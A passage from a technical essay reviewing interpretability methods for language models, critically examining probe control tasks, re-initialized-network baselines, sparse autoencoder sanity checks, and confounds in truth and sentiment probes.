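| 0 (word vectors before any context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
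| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, selectivity is negative, yet the real tags take little more than half as many bits as the random ones. At layer 1, a gap of less than six points in accuracy corresponds to a fivefold difference in bits. The contrast with the control task is larger at layer 2, but the real tags take fewer bits at layer 1, so which layer looks better depends on which measure one considers more important.

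Another objection is that control accuracy may not show how much of the task a method learns by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) read tags from the language model GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They trained vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. Prompting scored 94.28 percent on real tags and 74.48 on control tags, for a selectivity of 19.80. A linear classifier had a selectivity of 40.81, so prompting looked less trustworthy. But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, prompting barely beat guessing the most common tag, while the linear classifier beat it by much more. By this standard, prompting learned less of the task by itself.

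Its control accuracy also fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent in the random network, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. With prompting, much of the memorizing relies on GPT-2's own computation, and this lowers the method's selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on control accuracy varying with the representation, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat selectivity as a property of the probe alone, rather than a refutation of control tasks.

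### Control tasks in name only

Several papers cite Hewitt and Liang but leave out the fixed output for each word, so their control is a plain permutation test. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a probe on the activations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. Their control was a random permutation of the labels, repeated ten times. Control accuracy was necessarily close to 50 percent for every model, so the selectivity they report is accuracy minus chance.

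This omission matters because each country appears in many pairs. A probe could memorize that China borders a lot of countries and do fairly well without using the other country's location. A control task could give each country a fixed random label and apply it to every pair that lists the country first. Without a control like this, the result supports an association between activations and borders, but we can't tell how much of it comes from the probe memorizing individual countries.

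*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer (A, B, C or D) to each question in a multiple-choice benchmark about images. Probes trained on the real answers beat this control by more than 25 points, and the paper concludes that the result is not an artifact of the type of probe. But the random answers are independent of one another, so even a probe with unlimited capacity to memorize would score about 25 percent on held-out questions, and the comparison cannot detect such an artifact.

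*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control keeps more structure by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves any tendency of the labels to vary with position. Control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of what position alone predicts, while most probes trained on the real labels came close to 100 percent. The shuffle rules out position as the explanation for that high accuracy, though it doesn't measure memorization either.

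A control can also expose a flaw in the score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to decode an object's colour from activations and counted an answer as correct if it was among the decoder's top ten guesses. For one Llama model, the decoder scored 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control, and the control matched or beat the real task in all six models. There were only about eight colours, so a decoder that always ranked colours highest could do well whatever the object was. The control prevented six false positives. The paper also concludes that none of the decoders it tried could recover the information. A top-ten score is weak evidence for that, because even a perfect decoder would have little room to beat the control.

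Papers can avoid overclaiming by stating what each comparison is for. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a plain label shuffle and describes it as a check on the association between labels and activations. To test whether the input's wording already reveals the answer, it trains a separate classifier only on short character sequences from the text.

### Controls for position

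A probe can memorize more than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) study the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. They copy an activation from one of these steps into a second run, where the model must answer the same question immediately. They label the activation "recovering" if the model then answers correctly and "failed" if it doesn't. A linear probe predicts this label from the activation.

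Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas constructed two controls for this. The *origin control* draws one random label for each position and gives it to all activations at that position, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so every position keeps its real success rate. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks, where 0.5 is chance:

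| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that probes can memorize arbitrary labels for positions to some extent. The within-position control is more relevant to the worry because it measures how much the real success rates help a probe. They help little, and the real probe beat this control on every task in both models.

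However, a probe can do well on average and still fail on a particular task. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, below the origin control and just 0.042 above the within-position control.

The within-position shuffle also breaks the link between labels and questions. Some questions are probably easier to recover than others, so a probe could beat this control by recognizing easy questions, without distinguishing good activations from bad ones within the same chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas test on questions the probe has not seen, which prevents it from memorizing individual questions, but easy questions may have features in common. Comparing activations within each question would rule out this explanation.

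### Control tasks for interventions

Capacity is a problem for trained interventions too. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compare ways of finding directions that control a model's grammar. One of their tasks uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They take the activations h_b and h_s from the two sentences and replace the first one's projection onto a unit vector a with the second one's:

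h_b′ = h_b + (a·h_s − a·h_b)a

The effect is the resulting change in the log odds of "are" over "is". *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction to make this effect as large as possible. This gives DAS an advantage over a probe or a difference of means, which are fitted without the model's output, but DAS might also create a connection that the model did not have before.

For their control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones. A singular subject now calls for "dog" and a plural one for "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the averages over all tasks were:

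| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Selectivity can exceed the effect because the calculation picks the best token position only after the subtraction.)

DAS has by far the largest effect, but accounting for the control task removes most of its advantage, and the probe overtakes it. DAS can evidently train a direction that makes the model predict "dog" after a singular subject almost as readily as one that makes it predict "is".

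Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one keeps the sentences divided into singular and plural and changes only the words that stand for the two classes. A probe or a difference of means therefore produces the same direction. The control tests whether training an intervention can force an arbitrary output, but not whether the direction represents grammatical number or something correlated with it.

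### Probes can read arbitrary combinations

Linear probes can read some features that a language model has no obvious use for, which makes existence claims less informative in general. The *XOR*, or exclusive or, of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks put "Alice:" before half of the city statements and "Bob:" before the others, and included a version of each statement with "not". A model has no obvious use for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", but linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read it almost perfectly, as they could every other XOR Marks tried.

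Separate directions for "Alice" and "not" do not explain this. If the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, the XOR is the diagonal labelling that no straight line can separate, so with only these two directions a probe gets at most three of the four corners right, or 75 percent. The activations must also vary along some further direction that tracks the XOR. (Probes could not beat 75 percent after Marks scrambled the network's weights.)

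Suppose a control task assigns a random label to each of the four combinations of two binary features. The two features' original directions are enough for a probe to read every labelling except XOR and its opposite. If probes can also read XOR and its opposite, they can learn every one of these control tasks, so selectivity against them is close to zero for any label that depends only on the two features.

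Truth is an XOR in this dataset, because a statement is true if its city and country match or if it contains "not", but not both. A probe may therefore classify plain and negated statements correctly because the network represents matching names, negation and many incidental combinations, rather than because it represents truth. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs whose XOR might be readable. A claim that any one of these XORs is readable could be correct and still reveal little about how the network works.

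Researchers disagree about why the XORs are there. One reply to Marks's post suggests that interference may cause a network to compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, which would leave a trace of the combination. Another proposes that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might need them. A model might also need to combine other features with "not" to handle negation, but this wouldn't explain why probes could also read an XOR of "true" and "banana".

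If all these directions were equally prominent, probes would generalize very poorly. For example, a probe for a feature a might be trained on data where another feature b is always absent. With each feature coded as +1 or −1, a and the XOR of a and b have the same value on every training example, so the probe gives their directions equal weight. When b is present, the XOR has the opposite sign from a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy drops to 50 percent.

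Probes usually do better than that. Those that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, though probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it. Probes probably do better because activations vary less along XOR directions. In a small artificial network from *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading an XOR required weights as large as 13.3, while reading a single feature required none above 4. A penalty on large weights therefore tends to make a probe use the single feature. An existence claim is more informative if the paper also reports how strongly activations vary along the direction, because accuracy can be nearly perfect even for a combination that is barely present.

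## Would an untrained network show the same direction?

Permuted labels and control tasks change what a probe has to predict but leave the network unchanged, so they can't test whether training produced a direction. To test that, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones, run the same examples through this *re-initialized network*, fit a new probe and compare its accuracy with the original probe's. Probes on random networks often beat guessing by a wide margin, which makes this baseline harder to beat than chance.

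### Why random networks give good probes

Suppose a probe has to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and that it reads the average of all the activations in a review. In the simplest random network there are no layers, and each word v just has a random vector e_v, with 768 numbers as in BERT. If the word occurs c_v times in a review of n words, the average is

h = (1/n) Σ c_v e_v

and the probe computes

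w·h = (1/n) Σ c_v (w·e_v)

The probe therefore gives each word v a score, w·e_v, and averages the scores. Up to 768 random vectors are practically always linearly independent, so for that many words each score can be set independently, say +1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "awful". With a larger vocabulary, the scores can't all be set independently, but the probe is still a word-counting classifier, and counting words is a decent way to classify film reviews. The random vectors contain no information about the meaning of "awful", so the probe has to learn it from its training labels.

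Random layers on top of the word vectors do less damage than one might expect. Multiplying h by a random square matrix W can practically always be undone, so a probe can make up for it:

w·h = (W⁻ᵀw)·(Wh)

This may take larger weights, so a penalty on large weights can lower the accuracy. Language models also add each layer's output to the existing vector, which keeps the original word vector in the sum. Attention, the mechanism that copies information between tokens, still copies when its weights are random. This copying matters for the city statements because the probe reads the activation at the full stop. The full stop has the same word vector in every statement, so any difference there must come from other words. A random network passes on an arbitrary mix of those words' vectors, which may be enough for the probe to recognize the country.

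The gap between a trained and a random network should therefore be widest for labels that do not follow from individual words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such labels as a contrast. The XORs that Marks studied nearly fit this description, and probes could no longer read them reliably after Marks scrambled the network's weights.

### Which weights to randomize

Randomizing every weight tests the hypothesis that training did not make the concept easier to read. A common alternative keeps the trained *embeddings* (the word vectors at the network's input) and randomizes only the later layers. This tests the hypothesis that the later layers make the concept no easier to read than the embeddings do.

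A fully random network and a baseline that keeps the trained embeddings can give different results for the same probe. Training may place the embeddings of "Lyon" and "Marseille" close together because the two names occur in similar texts. A probe for latitude could then easily beat the fully random network, even if every layer after the embeddings contributed nothing. Only the comparison with trained embeddings is relevant to a claim that a network builds up a map of the world layer by layer.

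*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options. For example, comparison with a partly trained checkpoint can test whether the later part of training added anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this cannot test the accuracy of a linear probe. If R is the rotation, the probe Rw gives every rotated activation Rh the same score that w gives h, so every null result would tie with the real one and p would be 1. A rotation is better suited to claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them.

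### From a dead salmon to BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond significantly. The analysis had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. It correlates sentiment with the main directions of variation at each layer, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these. The paper considers another kind of false discovery harder to deal with, in which an effect is large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. It looks for this in three probing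 experiments.

The first experiment trains a linear probe on the average activation at each layer of BERT, using 1,000 film reviews, and repeats this on 20 re-initialized networks. Every trained layer does much better than random guessing, but none does significantly better than the re-initialized networks. The later layers do show a clear upward trend.

How much this counts against the sentiment probes depends on the number of random networks. With 20 of them, the lowest possible p is 1/21, so a layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. The non-significant results therefore mean only that at least one random network did as well at each layer. A revised version of the paper uses 100 random networks, so a non-significant result there means that at least five did as well. These results and the upward trend leave open whether training made sentiment somewhat easier to read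 in BERT's later layers. But most of what looked like evidence for a learned sentiment direction also appears in random networks.

The second experiment predicts parts of speech for the words in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only these layers remain significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks is also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The significance is somewhat fragile, because neither 20 nor 100 random networks are enough for a Bonferroni correction over BERT's twelve layers. A null of maxima would avoid the need for that correction.

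In the third experiment, probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. The dataset comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who used such probes to argue that language models represent space. The network is Pythia-160m, a small language model, and in this experiment the random networks keep its trained embeddings. Each probe is scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts for places left out of its training data.

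The embeddings alone reach an R² of about 0.45, which falls to about 0.38 after they pass through random layers. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which contradicted its description of 0.38 as a decrease.) The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the difference is about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks, mostly because the random networks differ so little from one another.

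The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support this, a trained layer has to beat the raw embeddings' R² of 0.45, not just the random layers' 0.38. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would only have lost less information than the random layers did.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same test applies to whole dictionaries of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns thousands of features, which researchers usually judge by automatic scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether those scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each.

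To score a feature, the researchers gave a larger language model texts in which the feature was active and had it write a description, such as "words about deadlines". They then marked words in other texts, only some of which had the feature active, and asked the model which marks fitted the description. Features with an accurate description get a high AUROC.

The scores from the trained and randomized versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, but for the smallest model the randomized versions scored lower. Standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were also broadly similar. The only clearly worse version kept all the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and its descriptions did little better than chance. Random weights with consistent word vectors gave higher scores than trained weights without them,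 which suggests that the scores depend heavily on word identity.

Heap and colleagues also compared the trained model with several kinds of random network. One used the weights that Pythia had before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and these networks resembled the trained model more closely. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because of the scale of the weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its own initial weights could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the model learned.

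Why would an SAE find tidy features in a random network? One explanation starts from inputs that are already sums of a few directions. Write the input as Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of mostly zeros. A random matrix W turns this into

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have moved, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can find the same features again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers create some of this structure. When they passed structureless noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured inputs. They did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

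### Are the features equally good?

Similar scores do not imply similar features. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the first version of the paper, one commenter argued that SAEs on random networks mostly find features that respond to a single token. A description like "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and check, so such features get high scores. The same commenter did not expect a random network to produce, for example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. Another commenter was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse in quality.

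The discussion also quotes an earlier control by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, and others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code. The researchers could not make much sense of the second group, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

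Heap and colleagues measured this difference. For each feature they computed the share p_t of its total activation that falls on each token t, and then the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy alone does not measure quality, because the version with noisy inputs had high entropy at every layer. But entropy and the description scores together distinguish trained from random models, which the scores alone do not.

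Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They point to earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because a rare word often has a specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, a random network that only preserves its sparse inputs would look better on language than on chess.

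### Freezing part of the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE to test whether an SAE's scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder holds one direction d_j per feature and rebuilds the activation from them:

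z_j = f(a_j·x + b_j), x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b

Here f sets most of the z_j to zero. In the *frozen decoder* baseline, the directions d_j stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains. The *frozen encoder* does the reverse for the vectors a_j. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction d_j move, provided that its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for one common SAE design at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token. Each number is an average over three runs:

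| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column shows the accuracy of a classifier that can use only the feature most closely related to a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. On a fourth measure, the accuracy of automatic descriptions, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

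Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current measures therefore cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. Their conclusion about the measures is well supported, but "match" is too strong. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across the models, layers and SAE designs they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

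The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and also the least random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.8²) with any perpendicular direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.021, so a soft-frozen direction's cosine with a useful direction can be about 29 times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but a direction may not need to be that close to be useful. They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

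The frozen decoder is a purer test for some columns of the table, but not for probing. Probing uses the feature values z_j, which come from the trained encoder, so the frozen decoder's score of 0.692 is not evidence that random directions can detect concepts. The frozen encoder, a more direct test, scored 0.638, significantly below the trained SAE but well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having many features helps, since some of 73,728 random features will correlate with almost any concept.

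The editing score also needs a baseline. It averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. At that layer the measure hardly distinguishes a trained SAE from a useless one, so a near-tie with the baselines there is uninformative. The gap is larger at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scores 0.72 and the one with a frozen decoder scores 0.55.

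Other evidence suggests that the measures are too coarse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard collection of SAE tests, including versions of the probing, description and editing scores. Two other tests failed outright, and one of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. The rest were noisier and distinguished SAEs less well than researchers had assumed.

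Korznikov and colleagues show the same weakness on artificial data with known features. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these designs found only 3. The fourth design recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, but on real activations its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained version.

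SAEs can pass this kind of test clearly when the task is more demanding. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, for example in formal mathematics. Its control is a random encoder with the same sparsity and the same number of features (131,072). The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random encoder did worse than the plain activations. The number of wins required to keep the paper's title was set in advance, as was the claim that would replace it if the random encoder did about as well as the trained one.

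Even for reconstruction, the random baseline's score varies with the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a frozen decoder with 1,024 random directions on vectors that summarize satellite observations. With 16 directions active, the decoder explained 78 percent of the variance in one dataset, more than the 70 percent explained by the 16 main directions of variation. In another dataset it explained 54 percent, while the trained SAE explained about 92 percent. Without the baseline, readers could not tell how much of the SAE's score came from learning the directions and how much from having many to choose from.

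### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interventions may also have this problem, even though they test what the network does with its activations. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* use interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They choose an *alignment map*, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of one input's activation with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

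The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. A linear map can only pick out directions, but a map with no limit on its flexibility can perform much of the algorithm's computation itself, much as a large enough probe can memorize its labels. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated whether causal abstraction is enough for interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for random networks. It adds that high accuracy for one algorithm does not rule out high accuracy for an incompatible one.

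For claims about directions, the map is linear by definition, which removes much of the freedom in fitting it. Some freedom remains if a researcher trains the direction to maximize an intervention's effect, as Arora and colleagues found when they trained directions to produce arbitrary words. The researcher can repeat the training on re-initialized networks to see how much of the accuracy the fitting procedure can achieve on its own.

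### Directions inherited from the embeddings

If a probe is clearly more accurate on a trained network than on re-initialized ones, the result supports the claim that training added readable structure. If it isn't, the direction may still be real, and the trained network may still use it. For example, a trained embedding for "awful" may contain a component for negative sentiment, and the later layers may use it to predict how the review continues. Replacing those layers with random ones could leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, because the embedding already contains the component.

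Even if a probe does as well on a fully random network as on the trained one, that result compares only probe performance. The probe finds a different vector in each random network, and no later layer there has learned to respond to it. In the trained network, later layers may respond strongly to the sentiment direction. Testing this requires steering along the direction or ablating it in the trained network and checking whether the output changes. A re-initialized network is a poor baseline for this test because its output is close to nonsense before any intervention.

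Training also teaches a network which names are closely associated. On the city statements, a probe that detects only this association would do better on the trained network than on any re-initialized one, and the researcher could easily report, mistakenly, that training had produced a direction for truth.

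## Does the direction carry the named concept or a correlated one?

Suppose 80 percent of the true statements in a dataset are long and 80 percent of the false ones are short. A direction that tracks only length will classify 80 percent of the statements correctly, and a researcher who trained it on truth labels may well call it a truth direction. Comparisons with shuffled labels and control tasks will not reveal the mistake. A comparison with a re-initialized network won't reveal it either if the network had to learn the correlated concept during training.

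### Shuffling within groups

Take 400 held-out statements, half of them true:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| True | 160 | 40 |
| False | 40 | 160 |

The length direction gets 320 of the 400 examples right, an accuracy of 80 percent. Under an ordinary shuffle, accuracy averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so 80 percent is 12 standard deviations above the null average.

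If the researcher now shuffles the labels separately within the long statements and within the short ones, 160 of the 200 long statements are still labeled "true" and 160 of the 200 short ones are still labeled "false". The length direction therefore scores exactly 80 percent in every shuffle, which equals its observed score, so p is 1. If the researcher also shuffles the training labels within groups and trains a new probe each time, these probes will learn length too and score about 80 percent. The baseline for showing that a probe tracks something besides length is therefore 80 percent rather than 50.

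This test can reject the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated among statements of similar length. Even then, a probe that scores 86 percent may get most of its accuracy from length and only a little from truth. The groups also have to be narrow, because if the true statements in a group are longer than the false ones, length will help the probe even within that group.

The method fails when the confound and the label coincide completely, and the researcher then needs different data. If every true statement is long and every false one is short, shuffling labels within each length group changes nothing, so p is 1 whatever the probe has learned.

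### Other tests against a rival

Researchers have three other ways to test a named rival, and each rejects a different hypothesis:

| Comparison | Hypothesis it can reject |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled within levels of the rival | Activations predict the labels only through the rival |
| A probe trained on the rival concept | A direction for the rival sorts the labels just as well |
| A dataset in which concept and rival disagree | The direction follows the rival when the two conflict |
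| A classifier that sees only the input text | Simple features of the text predict the labels just as well |

A probe for the rival needs training data in which the rival and the concept are unrelated. Length and truth are correlated in the 400 statements above, so a length probe trained on them could pick up some truth, just as a truth probe picks up length.

Testing the probe on data where the concept and its rival disagree is often the most informative of these tests, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. Suppose every true statement is short and every false one is long. A pure truth direction classifies them all correctly, while a pure length direction that labels long statements true gets them all wrong. Accuracy far below 50 percent is evidence that the probe follows the rival, and accuracy near 50 percent suggests that it follows neither or a mixture of the two.

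How to interpret a text-only comparison depends on how capable the classifier is. A classifier that only counts words or characters tests for shortcuts. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares deception probes with GPT-4o, which reads the same arguments and gives each a deception score. GPT-4o can judge an argument on its merits, so even if it did as well as the probe, that would not imply that the probe relies on a shortcut.

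### Finding knowledge without labels

The best-known case of mistaken identity concerns *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 as a way to find a network's knowledge without labels. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It normalizes the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that a probe can't simply tell the two words apart. Then it trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss as small as possible:

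(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term is zero when either probability is zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. Let h be 1 if a question contains the letter q and 0 otherwise, and set

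p⁺ = h, p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

One experiment tested CCS, a method that trains probes without labels, on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random after each prompt. CCS had done well on the original prompts, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent on the altered ones. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering,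 two simpler methods without labels, also switched to the added word. A probe trained on sentiment labels still worked, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

It is odd that a linear probe can do this, because "banana" occurs in both texts of a pair and the probe has to give them opposite answers. This requires a direction for the XOR of the added word and the answer. Marks doubted that such directions existed and began his experiments on XORs to try to disprove the idea.

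Random words are an artificial rival, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods without labels now predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. (With a model trained to follow instructions, a similarly clear result required Alice to repeat herself several times.)

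In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then presented a new text without her opinion on it. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods were less affected.

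Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in their experiment with stated opinions, a probe might detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matches the one at the end of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the probes did not follow the review's sentiment, but it does not show that they represent what Alice believes.

### A partial repair

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, replied with a method that resembles shuffling within groups. They average the two activations of each contrast pair, sort these averages into clusters and normalize the activations within each cluster. If all the "Banana" prompts land in one cluster, normalizing there removes what they have in common. On the language model Mistral-7B, this recovered much of the lost accuracy:

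| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In the replication, Alice's stated opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The effect of her unstated opinion did not appear in any of three models, and ordinary CCS remained accurate in all three.

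Farquhar and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how the prompt describes the task, and clustering did not help with this. On a set of common claims, CCS scored 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor and 0.66 with a plain prompt. With clustering, the scores were 0.76 and 0.65. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

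The method works without anyone naming the confound in advance, but only if the confound is prominent enough to form clusters and is the same in both texts of a pair. The property "most people believe this" changes between "Yes" and "No" much as truth does, so it largely cancels out of the averages and the clusters will miss it.

### The word "not"

Probes trained with labels have their own difficulties. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about several topics, and these also worked on topics left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Close association and truth disagree on such statements. These are the accuracies for scientific facts:

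| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the plain version of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, but still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. That feature can't simply be truth with "not" ignored, because a probe that ignored "not" would have scored only about 18 percent on the negated facts.

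CCS reached a low loss on pairs of a statement and its negation, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. The probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, it gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and those with "not" 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. Normalizing the two groups separately should have prevented this, but the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, so they could use differences that remain after the group averages are made equal.

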